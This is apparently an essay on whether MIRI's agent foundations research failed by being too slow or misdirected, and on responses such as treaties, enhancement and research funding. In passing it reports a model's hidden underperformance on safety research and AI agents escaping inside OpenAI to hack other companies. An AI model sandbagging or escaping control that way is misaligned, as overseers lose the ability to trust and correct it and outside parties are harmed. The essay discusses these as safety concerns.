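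More reviewers can handle many separate papers because they can work in parallel. A theory whose steps depend on each other is harder to review. If it had 50 major steps and people needed two weeks to absorb each one before the next could begin, review alone would take almost two years. That is nearly 8 percent of a 25-year chain, which rules out a one-year window according to the earlier table, however fast the AI is.

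Carlsmith suggests letting the research continue while people check earlier results and step in only when they find a problem. Human review then delays the research only when something goes wrong. But everything built on a mistake may have to be discarded along with it, and this is most likely in conceptual work, where mistakes are hardest to see.

AI can also make its own work easier to understand. When Moshkovitz wanted a clear statement of one component of the Unique Games proof, she asked Astra, which assembled it from claims scattered through the paper. Khanna and his colleagues apparently turned raw AI output into a simplified paper within a couple of weeks, since GPT-6.2, the version of Astra they used, came out only in mid-November. But they were three experts working on one algorithm in a field they knew well. It is less clear that anyone could do the same with a new account of minds,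 though Soares's case for deconfusion depends on finished concepts being easy to pass on.

Perhaps people needn't understand the theory at all. Carlsmith thinks that building a safe superintelligence requires deep understanding, but that the understanding could be AI's. In an update to the same October post, *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives the uses people could make of new ideas as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless one is happy to outsource using them as well. People would lose some insight if they left the understanding of ordinary mathematics to AI, but doing the same with alignment would mean trusting AI about whether to trust it.

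### Handing over unfinished work

Foundational research may be worth doing even if people can't finish it. In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that human researchers can leave partial work for later AI to complete. Even a very incomplete agenda gives people something specific to ask for, so they rely less on the AI's judgment about what to study. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which have no hope of practical use for decades at human speed.

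This seems to save little time. If people complete eight years of a 25-year theory before handing it over, AI thinking ten times as fast needs 1.7 years for the rest, instead of 2.5 for the whole. Eight years of human work would save less than ten months, and the saving shrinks as AI gets faster. Nesov's case therefore has to rest on people guiding which questions AI works on, and the *TASTE* results strengthen that part. If AI can prove almost anything but can't tell which questions matter, a few people with good judgment could contribute more by choosing the questions than by proving theorems themselves.

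Readers disagreed about who would direct the AI. One thought that AI companies would use most of their computing power for their own research, so an agenda their leaders didn't respect would never get any. On this view, theorists should work on their credibility and their ability to supervise AI agents. Another replied that several companies have plenty of computing power, and theorists need only one of them to sell access to a strong model. Outside mathematicians got to use Astra this way. Buying access would stop working if companies withheld their best models, for instance because of their value in cyberattacks, or if progress became so fast that a model three months old was far behind.

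The reader who replied most harshly estimated that short timelines make deep theory ten times less useful. This reader argued that deep theory takes time away from work on present systems or policy, and that researchers who love theory have an obvious motive to believe in a handover to AI. A flawed agenda could also entrench bad ideas in the AI that inherits it. Soares makes the same complaint about how fields train human students.

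That risk depends on what people give the AI system. A list of theorems would show it what follows from MIRI's definitions, which it could probably have worked out itself. A record of the definitions researchers tried and rejected, with their reasons, would give it examples of the judgment it seems to lack, and would be less likely to commit it to a wrong framework.

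## Was the program too slow, or was it wrong?

MIRI's theory is only worth finishing, whether by people or AI, if the work was heading somewhere useful. Calling the program "too slow" implies that with more time, it would have produced a theory that helps people align real systems. Nobody can check that directly, because the program didn't get that time. But we can compare "too slow" with three rival explanations, since each leads us to expect something different.

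| Explanation | What more time would have brought | What we should see in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow | A theory that works on real systems | Results that build on each other and begin to reach the hardest problems |
| Wrong objects of study | More theorems about idealized minds | Progress on those minds that never carries over to trained systems |
| Badly carried out | Little, without new people or methods | Somebody else getting further with the same ideas |
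| No theory needed | A theory that nobody uses | Ordinary methods that keep working as AI overtakes its makers |

The lack of a finished theory doesn't show whether the program was too slow or wrong. A program that needs 25 years would have no finished theory after four, and neither would one that will never produce a theory. Since a program that never produces a theory also misses the deadline, every failed program is too slow in a trivial sense.

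The distinction matters because a program's chance of helping is its chance of finishing in time multiplied by the chance that the finished theory would be useful. If a finished theory has an 80 percent chance of being useful, the deadline is the main obstacle. If it has a 10 percent chance, the program would still have a 90 percent chance of failing even with unlimited time.

### The 2020 statement of failure

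MIRI's best-known admission of failure covers only one of its two programs. In a 2020 update, MIRI said it was giving up on its 2017 research directions, a mostly unpublished search for a kind of AI that people could understand and align. A MIRI employee corrected some readers who thought it was also abandoning agent foundations, its other program. The same update presented new work in agent foundations, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

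Soares was explaining a decision about where to work when he wrote that the 2017 project had "largely failed", and slowness was only part of his reason. He also judged the pace of the research against how far off AGI seemed and how hard alignment looked, so the same pace would have become "too slow" if either estimate got worse.

He left open whether the cause was poor execution, a difficult subject or a flawed theory. Only a difficult subject fits "too slow" well, because more years of work may solve a hard problem. More years wouldn't fix a flawed theory, and they would help a badly run project only if its management changed.

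The rest of the update slightly favors poor execution as the explanation. MIRI reported that many people, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and that someone might yet rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in the team's approach. But its leaders preferred to look for better plans, possibly by committing to an entirely new approach. People who are only short of time don't usually start over unless they expect the new approach to be much faster, so the leaders probably doubted the way the work was being done as well as its pace.

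Later summaries left out the uncertainty. One MIRI employee wrote that the institute had gone "all-in" on the 2017 directions and then concluded that the work was progressing too slowly to offer significant hope. In a funding update, MIRI (2024) went further and said that alignment research, both at MIRI and in the larger field, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

The 2024 statement is a judgment about where the field stood relative to AGI. It can't mean that everybody was on the right path and ran out of time, because in 2020 MIRI's leaders already thought much of the field was working on the wrong things. They were pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from other researchers, and they didn't expect their own next project to resemble what was popular elsewhere. The statement is compatible with all three of the causes Soares had listed four years earlier.

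### Where agent foundations advanced

Agent foundations left a better public record, including Soares's scores for its topics. He scored each topic from 1 to 5 by its largest technical result of the year, so ten small results score no higher than one. MIRI published his forecasts next to the outcomes.

| Topic | 2015 forecast | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
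| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first three rows are about how an ideal mind would reason and make decisions, and progress there met or beat the forecast every time. The last two rows are about whether people can correct the mind, and what it is trying to achieve, which is closer to what most people mean by alignment. Progress there fell short of the forecast three times out of four and matched it once.

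The group's record on error tolerance looks more like a failure to find a workable approach than like slow progress. Soares expected modest progress two years in a row, got limited progress both times, and then cut his forecast to the minimum.

A version of MIRI's 2014 agenda, titled *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, said that the design of reliable agents offered the most questions that researchers could already work on. That made it a sensible place to start, but it also means that the high scores partly reflect which questions were ready for mathematics. MIRI also expected error tolerance to offer a number of tractable problems, but two years of work produced little to support that.

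Defenders can answer that the order was deliberate, because if the research is serial, the other topics have to wait for the foundations. The third row offers some evidence that progress on one topic was helping another. Soares forecast a 1 for Vingean reflection in 2016 and gave it a 4, so progress was faster than he had expected. MIRI said most of that progress came from methods based on probability, which its decision theorists then adopted in place of methods based on proof.

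Perhaps error tolerance would have been next. The result most likely to help, logical induction, was published in late 2016, within months of the last scores.

Neglect could also explain the low scores, since MIRI didn't publish how many hours it spent on each topic. But in 2016 it began a second agenda, on aligning machine learning systems, and counted most of that work under error tolerance or value specification. Those two topics therefore got some new attention that year and still scored 1 and 2. All these figures are one man's ratings of his own institute over two years. They show that progress was uneven, but not that the harder topics were out of reach.

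### Would a finished theory have been useful?

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set aside whether MIRI's research would mature in time. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (Dewey, 2017), a careful early critique, he asked how likely the research was to help significantly if it reached a high level of maturity. He put the chance at about 20 percent if people did little other alignment research, and at about 10 percent given the other research he expected them to do.

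"Highly reliable agent design" covers the agent foundations topics in the first three rows of the table, so Dewey doubted the usefulness of the topics on which MIRI was making progress. MIRI had made the least progress on value specification and error tolerance. Researchers elsewhere had taken up those topics, and Dewey's technical advisers consistently found them more promising.

Dewey found no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. The closest work was Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an ideal agent built on it, and neither seemed to have been much use for real systems beyond inspiring a few researchers. He thought if such descriptions were going to matter for advanced AI, some should already be useful for the AI of 2017. He also worried that any practical approximation to the ideal might lose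 the properties that made the ideal attractive.

Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed MIRI papers for Open Philanthropy, and after reading the reviews, its staff saw little potential in the work. Dewey counted this as further evidence that few AI researchers were enthusiastic. But he allowed that the lack of enthusiasm could have social causes, since professional philosophers had also mostly ignored MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance in their field.

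He preferred to train AI directly on human reasoning, using examples and feedback, and to design it to consult people when it was unsure. If missing theory did leave dangerous gaps, he expected some of the resulting failures to show up early enough for researchers to notice and respond.

Events since then have mostly supported Dewey's view. Much of the 20 percent came from the possibility that advanced AI would look nothing like the machine learning of 2017. Advanced AI has turned out to use neural networks trained by gradient descent, so his reasoning would now give a lower figure. Developers also did roughly what he recommended by training models on human writing and then on human feedback.

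Soares replied in the comments that he didn't expect AGI to need flawless code or a proof of safety. He worried about an early choice that looks minor but proves very hard to undo. His example was a decision the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision is still a major source of security holes. He also predicted how a careful AGI project would probably fail. Either it wouldn't manage to build AGI, or its developers would easily see that their system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in any reasonable time.

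The second half of that prediction has held up fairly well. For instance, OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance on safety research but did not find its exact cause. This supports Soares's belief that developers would lack understanding when they needed it, but it doesn't show that agent foundations would have supplied that understanding.

Another commenter suspected that learning from people looked more promising than MIRI's work only because fewer critics had examined it. Paul Christiano, whose version of the idea had influenced Dewey, answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticize, and that many of their problems would also arise in MIRI's program. Logical inductors, for example, can be unreliable in much the same ways as machine learning. If he was right, MIRI was studying some of the right problems, but practical researchers would run into them anyway.

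### Momentum or fitness?

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a more general reason for doubt in 2018. He suspected that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum, since the minds we can examine, in people, animals and neural networks, are all messy. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but it has no simple formula because it depends on nearly everything about an animal and its environment. Ngo thought that many people around MIRI assumed intelligence was like momentum, an attitude he called "realism about rationality".

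If intelligence is like fitness, a search for its basic equations won't succeed even if it runs for 250 years instead of 25, because researchers would be studying the wrong objects.

One reader answered with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that the planets must move in circles because circles are simple, and the other replies that nature is too complicated for any exact rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the true orbits. Ngo agreed about the planets, but asked the reader to imagine the same argument about what makes startups succeed. In that case, searching for elegant equations could waste a lot of time, while people who experiment make progress.

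Others denied that agent foundations depended on realism about rationality. A critic of Ngo's essay wrote that giving it up would hardly change how important MIRI's style of research seemed. Clearer concepts can be useful without being exact, as fitness has been in biology. That defense is reasonable for deconfusion, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted a theory precise enough to build from.

Ngo now holds a view very close to the one he criticized. In a 2026 history of the field, he called agent foundations the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. He points out that physics looked too complicated for a short theory before Newton, as life did before Darwin, and that it is hard to tell a subject nobody understands from one that really is messy. He admits that some fields have stayed messy. This is a good argument for looking for a simple theory of agency,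 but it isn't evidence that one exists.

A related complaint is that MIRI planned for the wrong kind of machine. Yudkowsky was skeptical of neural networks for years. He has since acknowledged that this was a mistake, and critics are puzzled that his conclusions stayed the same when the technology changed. A MIRI employee replied in 2025 that those conclusions never depended on how anyone built AGI. The employee argued that alignment would be hard even in a machine built from parts people understood, and that neural networks make it harder.

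That is a fair answer to critics who think the change should have made MIRI less worried, but it is a weaker defense of the research program. A warning can apply to every kind of AI, whereas a theory has to apply to the systems people build, and a theory of clean reasoning is harder to apply to a trained network than to a program whose parts have known functions.

### The argument over experiments

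The dispute became more specific in 2025, when Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, tried to explain the field to outsiders. He wrote that he found it hard to think of an experiment relevant to his work. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents but haven't yet understood it. Someone who knows what a computing machine is can work out a lot of computability theory without running tests. Powerful agents also don't exist yet, so researchers can't experiment on them.

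One reader objected that for every mathematical model that captures something real, there are countless similar ones that don't, and only observation can tell them apart. Computation may be a rare case of an informal idea with a neat definition, so researchers shouldn't assume that agency has one too. The reader also noted that people and current AI models both behave like agents in some ways and not in others. A theory of agency should help explain which ways, and researchers can easily question today's models to check.

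The critic then quoted Soares, who wrote that the first minds humanity makes will by default be a "spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If the theory doesn't apply to people or current models because they are too messy, it may not apply to the first AGI either.

Defenders replied that experimenters also discard most of their ideas, and that a few theoretical successes, such as information theory and Turing machines, account for a large share of scientific progress. But Turing's definition of computation soon proved useful to people who built things, while agent foundations still has no comparable success a decade after logical induction.

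Other theorists rejected Altair's picture of the field and said they do want testable predictions. One gave an example involving Solomonoff induction's "universal distribution", which treats a sequence of symbols as more probable if short programs can produce it. The theorist had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences drawn from this distribution, given only the earlier symbols and no extra training, and an experiment found that they apparently were. In 2025, Peter Bloem separately found that first training a model on a task of this kind improved its later performance at predicting ordinary text.

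These are real links between an idealized theory and working systems, which Dewey hadn't been able to find, but they give MIRI's case limited support. Solomonoff proposed his method in the 1960s, so its success doesn't show that the 2014 agenda added anything. The results are also about prediction, which was already going well. A comparable result about goals would be much stronger evidence. For example, it might let researchers correctly identify in advance which trained systems will resist correction, where ordinary testing gives no warning. The theorist who made the prediction called the connection "very loose" and was looking for a better example.

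### Do current methods make the theory unnecessary?

Some researchers now think the theory is unnecessary. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

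They are optimistic for two main reasons. Language models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, so developers don't have to specify those values from scratch. Capabilities have also improved in fairly small steps, which lets developers fail, learn and try again. Both facts weaken parts of the 2014 agenda, which treated value specification as a basic unsolved problem.

But Soares and Fallenstein pointed out in 2014 that understanding human values isn't the same as acting on them. Improving in small steps also helps only while people can recognize a failure and survive it.

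Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists what must be true for current methods to be enough, including that progress stays smooth, that relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that models don't form hidden goals during training. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on these methods, mostly at AI companies.

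Several people who do that work think it hasn't yet been tested on the models that matter most. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working in "easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expected many techniques to start breaking down once models reached that level. The claim that no theory is needed depends on what happens then, so good behavior from earlier models is encouraging but not conclusive.

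The optimists also made their claims before the worst incidents of 2026. That summer, a reader told Ngo that technical safety work had become surprisingly good. Ngo found the remark bizarre after several cases of AI agents hacking computer systems on their own.

A middle position is that current methods work but are also too slow. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* says language models have made its author less worried than five years ago, but still finds alignment behind schedule. So slowness doesn't distinguish MIRI's theory from the practical work that largely replaced it. The difference is that practical researchers can point to systems that behave better because of their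 work.

As a small hedge, OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside research. It said that foundational work unlike its own would be especially important if today's dominant methods failed to scale. A company can reasonably fund such work without expecting its own methods to fail.

### What the theorists have to show

The warmest defense of MIRI's record comes from the employee who said its conclusions never depended on how anyone built AGI. Speaking only for himself, he said the Agent Foundations team felt to him "like it was a slam dunk at the time", because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas became foundational to discussions of agency. He also thought a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

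He judged the team by the quality and influence of its research, and by that standard he has a good case. Researchers across the field now argue about alignment using concepts that MIRI helped develop, such as corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to accept correction. But a program can produce good, influential research without bringing anyone closer to aligning a real system.

One early participant in agent foundations, whose result on cooperation between programs became part of the literature, wrote in 2026 that the field has little connection to aligning the AI that companies are developing now. He called it "an extremely fun field" of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserves funding.

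Other theorists are still trying to make the connection. In 2026 several former MIRI researchers, including Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, joined a new team at Resolution, the organization whose AI agents wrote the computer-checked proof in algebraic geometry. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists three projects: how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

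The first builds on condensation, a theory Eisenstat published in 2025. The theory treats concepts as a way of organizing information so that a mind can find what it needs for a given question. It suggests that minds that organize the same information efficiently should end up with roughly matching concepts. Wentworth and Lorell reached a similar conclusion by a different route, using natural latents.

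This is the most promising sign that the theory is approaching the problems where MIRI was stuck. If an AI's concepts match ours, people may be able to locate its version of a human goal and aim the system at it, which would be progress on value specification. The fact that two groups arrived at similar ideas also suggests that there is something to find. But matching concepts are still far from a controllable goal, because an AI can represent what people want accurately and still pursue something else.

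Gillen, who is still doing this research, accepts much of the case against relying on it. He thinks it is unlikely to be very useful if developers build superintelligence soon, and he says the same of most AI safety research. He expects the theory to matter only if there is time, which amounts to saying that the program is too slow.

The founders of Resolution say that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the most advanced models. They say this is partly because small groups can't afford the engineers and computing power to try their ideas on large systems, and partly because groups whose theories could fill each other's gaps work separately. On this account, earlier theorists had useful ideas but were badly placed to apply them, which is closest to the "badly carried out" verdict.

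Resolution now has the money to find out whether the program was too slow or wrong. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is more than 20 times what MIRI spent in 2020, the year it spent the most between 2019 and 2023. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, where Dewey once gave MIRI's work a 10 percent chance of being very helpful, so the same funder is now paying for a much larger test of theory. But agent foundations is only one part of Resolution's program, and success in another part wouldn't vindicate MIRI.

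### A verdict for each program

MIRI abandoned its 2017 research directions, but nobody knows whether they failed because they were too slow or because they were wrong. Soares was in the best position to judge, and he couldn't say which. Outsiders have almost no results to examine.

Each additional year would also have helped less than the one before, as developers invested more heavily in gradient descent, the method the program was meant to replace.

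The verdict on agent foundations is different. The program wasn't slow at the problems it knew how to attack. Soares scored its progress at least as high in 2016 as in 2015 on every topic, and its methods were spreading from one topic to another. But it hadn't found a way to approach error tolerance, it had made little progress on value specification, and nobody has yet used its results to align a trained system. That record fits a sound program at an early stage, and it also fits a program that was good at idealized problems because they were idealized. Dewey's doubts and the thin record of predictions since then make the second reading more likely, though it is still some way from being established.

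The evidence is ambiguous because MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere after about four years, just after logical induction, one of its best results. It switched because another program seemed likely to produce results sooner, so nobody has seen what a well-funded team could have done with ten more uninterrupted years. The smaller group that carried on produced new frameworks, such as Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, that had no clear link to real systems. That is mild evidence against the program, but a handful of people working beside a larger project is a weak test of it.

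AI could now provide a better test of whether the program was too slow or wrong. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI, though he isn't sure how much that will help. If AI does decades' worth of mathematics in a few years and the theory still doesn't help anyone correct a trained system, lack of time will be a much weaker explanation. It won't be ruled out entirely, because AI is much better at proving theorems than at choosing definitions, and the theory may be missing a definition.

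## What should be done if the theory cannot arrive in time?

Anyone who expects AGI to arrive before the theory has to decide what to do now, without knowing whether the theory would have worked. The argument that the theory will come too late fails if any of its four premises is false, so most responses try to make one of them false.

| Response | Premise it tries to change | What has to go right |
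|---|---|---|
| Halt AI development by international agreement | AGI arrives before the theory | Rival governments agree, and the halt lasts for years |
| Make people smarter first | Nothing can compress the decades enough | Enhancement works, and AGI waits for it |
| Withhold research that speeds up AI | AGI arrives before the theory | Many researchers hold back, and others don't soon find the same things |
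| Keep funding theory as a long shot | None directly, but it bets that one is wrong | A short path exists, or somebody else wins a delay |

### Lengthening the time

MIRI's 2024 update called for an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had previously put much more hope in technical work, because such an agreement would obviously be hard to get and enforce. It said it changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope in how the public and officials would respond.

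The second reason came from events in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking guests how likely they thought doom was. These events showed that the risk was getting attention, but not that governments were willing to sign a treaty. MIRI wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

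Harlan Stewart, who runs MIRI's newsletter, described the organization's goal as halting the development of superintelligence "for a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward. MIRI doesn't want a permanent ban, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

If MIRI's eight years of foundational research count toward the 25 needed for a foundational theory, theorists who resume in January 2027 have 17 years of work left. The table shows how many years a halt would have to last to give them that time, if AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of the given year and AI progress later resumes from where it stopped.

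| AGI without a halt | 17 years of theory left | 17 years, then five of engineering | All 25 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16 years | 21 years | 24 years |
| 2032 | 11 years | 16 years | 19 years |
| 2040 | 3 years | 8 years | 11 years |

A six-month pause would barely help the theory, though it might help people who work on present systems. Better tools could help the theory much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current AI. If that AI only doubled the theorists' speed, the 11-year halt in the table would shrink to two and a half years.

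In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), Aaron Scher described a plan for an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. He compared this to past arms control agreements, but acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. They could have the same difficulty with alignment theory, because a good theory of minds would probably also help people build them. A treaty meant to give alignment theorists more time would therefore need rules that let them continue their research.

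As a fallback for governments that aren't ready for a halt, MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends building an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally) and using it for a coordinated halt later.

### A dissent inside MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, who then managed MIRI's research program, disagreed in a footnote to the 2024 update. She supported a short-term push on policy and communications but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people to run experiments.

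Thiergart also wanted the research to shift toward supporting regulation, for example by working out how safety standards could use measurements properly. She thought MIRI could draw on its experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for this. She saw a need for stronger technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, rather than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Over the following one to three years, she expected more from influencing companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulatory success.

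Nearly three years later, no international halt is in force, so she was right not to count on quick success. Her alternative hasn't stopped the race either. But her dissent shows that theorists can still contribute even if we give up on finishing the theory in time, since some of what they know could help to design the rules.

Another objection came from a reader of the update, who worried that if MIRI told everyone that alignment is hard, and companies then made progress or appeared to, people would stop listening to MIRI's other warnings. A defender of the strategy replied that they were comfortable relying on the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, and would be much less keen on government intervention without it. For people who reason this way, the argument about serial time supports the case for a halt, and evidence that AI can do the theory quickly would weaken both the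 argument and the case for a halt.

### The case for delay in late 2026

MIRI's budget has followed its strategy. It projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that includes most of its governance work. It still supports a small amount of technical alignment research. Its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million against a $6 million target. But MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

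In 2024 MIRI thought it was worth laying the groundwork for policy in case a major but survivable AI disaster alarmed governments. The summer of 2026 partly tested that idea. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Those incidents were alarming but haven't produced a halt.

Some people outside MIRI now want a delay too. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thinks AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. This pause would end once security was good enough, possibly long before anyone finished an alignment theory.

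Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, agreed in November that the United States should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. But Patel also quotes this doubt about acting immediately from their discussion: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that begins without public support may collapse after a year or two, and theorists need one that lasts. Waiting for support is also risky, because people might not be convinced until there is already a system that nobody can stop.

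### Making people smarter first

Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They want people to use the extra time to pursue cognitive enhancement first, for instance through uploading, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. The smarter people would then work out alignment. MIRI's 2024 update attributes this view to the two of them and notes that others at the institute have different levels of hope in technical work.

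Their enhancement proposal challenges the premise that the decades of research can't be shortened. Hiring adds more researchers of ordinary ability, whereas a much abler researcher might see in one year what others would take ten years to see, or would never see. Soares also preferred enhancement to a direct attempt at AGI because the risks are far lower and it's much clearer what success would look like. With AI, regulators may find it hard to tell when it has become safe to resume work.

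But enhancement is slow too. Genetic enhancement of embryos would take about 25 years to produce researchers, even if it worked the first time, because the children would have to grow up and train. Uploading could skip childhood, but the science is at an early stage. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram isn't yet a working copy. Drugs or implants for adults might be quicker, but nobody has shown that they can turn a good theorist into a much better one.

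In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Children born in 2028 would be 17 by then. Enhancement therefore depends on a halt, probably a longer one than the theory alone would need.

It may not even be the faster route. Suppose enhanced researchers can start in *G* years and then work *k* times as fast as people do now. They finish a theory that needs *L* years of ordinary serial work after *G* + *L* ÷ *k* years, while ordinary researchers who start today finish after *L* years. Waiting for enhancement is faster only if

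*L* > *G* × *k* ÷ (*k* − 1).

If *G* is 25 years and enhanced people work twice as fast, waiting for them produces the theory sooner only if it would take ordinary people more than 50 years. If they work five times as fast, it would have to take ordinary people more than 31 years. If the theory would take 25 years, ordinary people would finish it just as the enhanced people were starting.

The proposal therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks ordinary people would take much longer than 25 years, or would get the theory wrong and not notice. Yudkowsky seems to hold such a view. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, and said he expected aligning a superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Irving indicated strong disagreement. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update had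 already objected that nobody has ruled out that unenhanced people could succeed.

### Not spending the time that is left

Researchers who can't negotiate treaties or enhance brains can still decide what to publish. In 2022 Soares asked people not to "burn the timeline", that is, not to bring AGI closer by advancing AI's capabilities. He argued that small acts of restraint would add up to more time for everyone. Unlike a halt, this requires no agreement, though each person changes the date very little.

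One of his readers thought that a bright doctoral student who dropped out of a race that includes DeepMind, OpenAI, universities all over the world and the Chinese government would move the date of AGI by "about zero". The reader added that a student who avoids promising ideas for fear of advancing AI will understand AI less well, and may overestimate how easily such ideas work. The reader advised trying hard to beat the best results on some benchmark, such as Atari video games, and not publishing anything worrying.

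Another reader agreed about not publishing but rejected the arithmetic, because most people's expected effect on solving alignment is also about zero, and nobody takes that as a reason not to try. The reader argued for weighing the likely gain from a piece of work against its likely harm. They added that students can also learn by reproducing published results and testing how well they hold up.

Some invented numbers show how small the effect is. If 10,000 researchers together bring AGI forward by ten years, each accounts for less than nine hours on average. If 20 theorists have 1,000 person-years of work to do and are short of labor, they need 50 years, and losing one of them adds more than two and a half years. A talented person can therefore do far more good by joining a small field than by staying out of a large one. If some time spent on capabilities makes that person a much better alignment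 researcher, the benefit outweighs the harm of bringing AGI forward by nine hours.

But the average is misleading for rare discoveries. Most machine learning papers hardly affect AI timelines, while an idea as important as the transformer might shorten them by months or more. That favors a rule about what researchers publish over one about what they study, because keeping a major result private could gain a lot of time, at least until somebody else finds it.

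Secrecy also hinders theoretical work, as MIRI expected when it kept its 2017 program private. Resolution plans to check each piece of work for dangerous uses and then, by default, publish it openly and quickly, which better suits a field where people need to build on each other's results.

### More independent starting points

The remaining response is to keep working on the theory even though it will probably be late. The reader who doubted that MIRI had ruled out success by unenhanced people worried about the growing push toward policy and established research programs, and wanted a larger share of the field's effort to go to people developing their own approaches. Separate approaches are useful because research groups that share a mistake will all fail together.

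Funding many long shots helps much more when their chances of success are independent. Suppose a funder supports 60 projects, each with a 1 percent chance of finding what the field needs. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one project succeeds is about 45 percent. If all 60 projects rest on the same assumption, and it has a 1 percent chance of being right, that probability is at most 1 percent.

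The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a current example of such a portfolio. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including OpenAI's contribution, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries, or about £450,000 per project. AISI had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Fewer than one applicant in 13 got a grant.

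The fund supports work in many disciplines, including cognitive science, so only part of the £27 million goes to theory. The theory it asks for also differs from MIRI's early work. *Learning Theory*, one of UK AISI's research agendas, seeks guarantees for agents that could run on the hardware companies use for their largest models, so that proofs apply to real systems instead of "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". This addresses Daniel Dewey's complaint that nobody had used a theory of ideal reasoning to fix a working system, but the agenda only asks for such a result, which will be much harder to produce.

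The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Irving and several colleagues from AISI's alignment team have founded Resolution.

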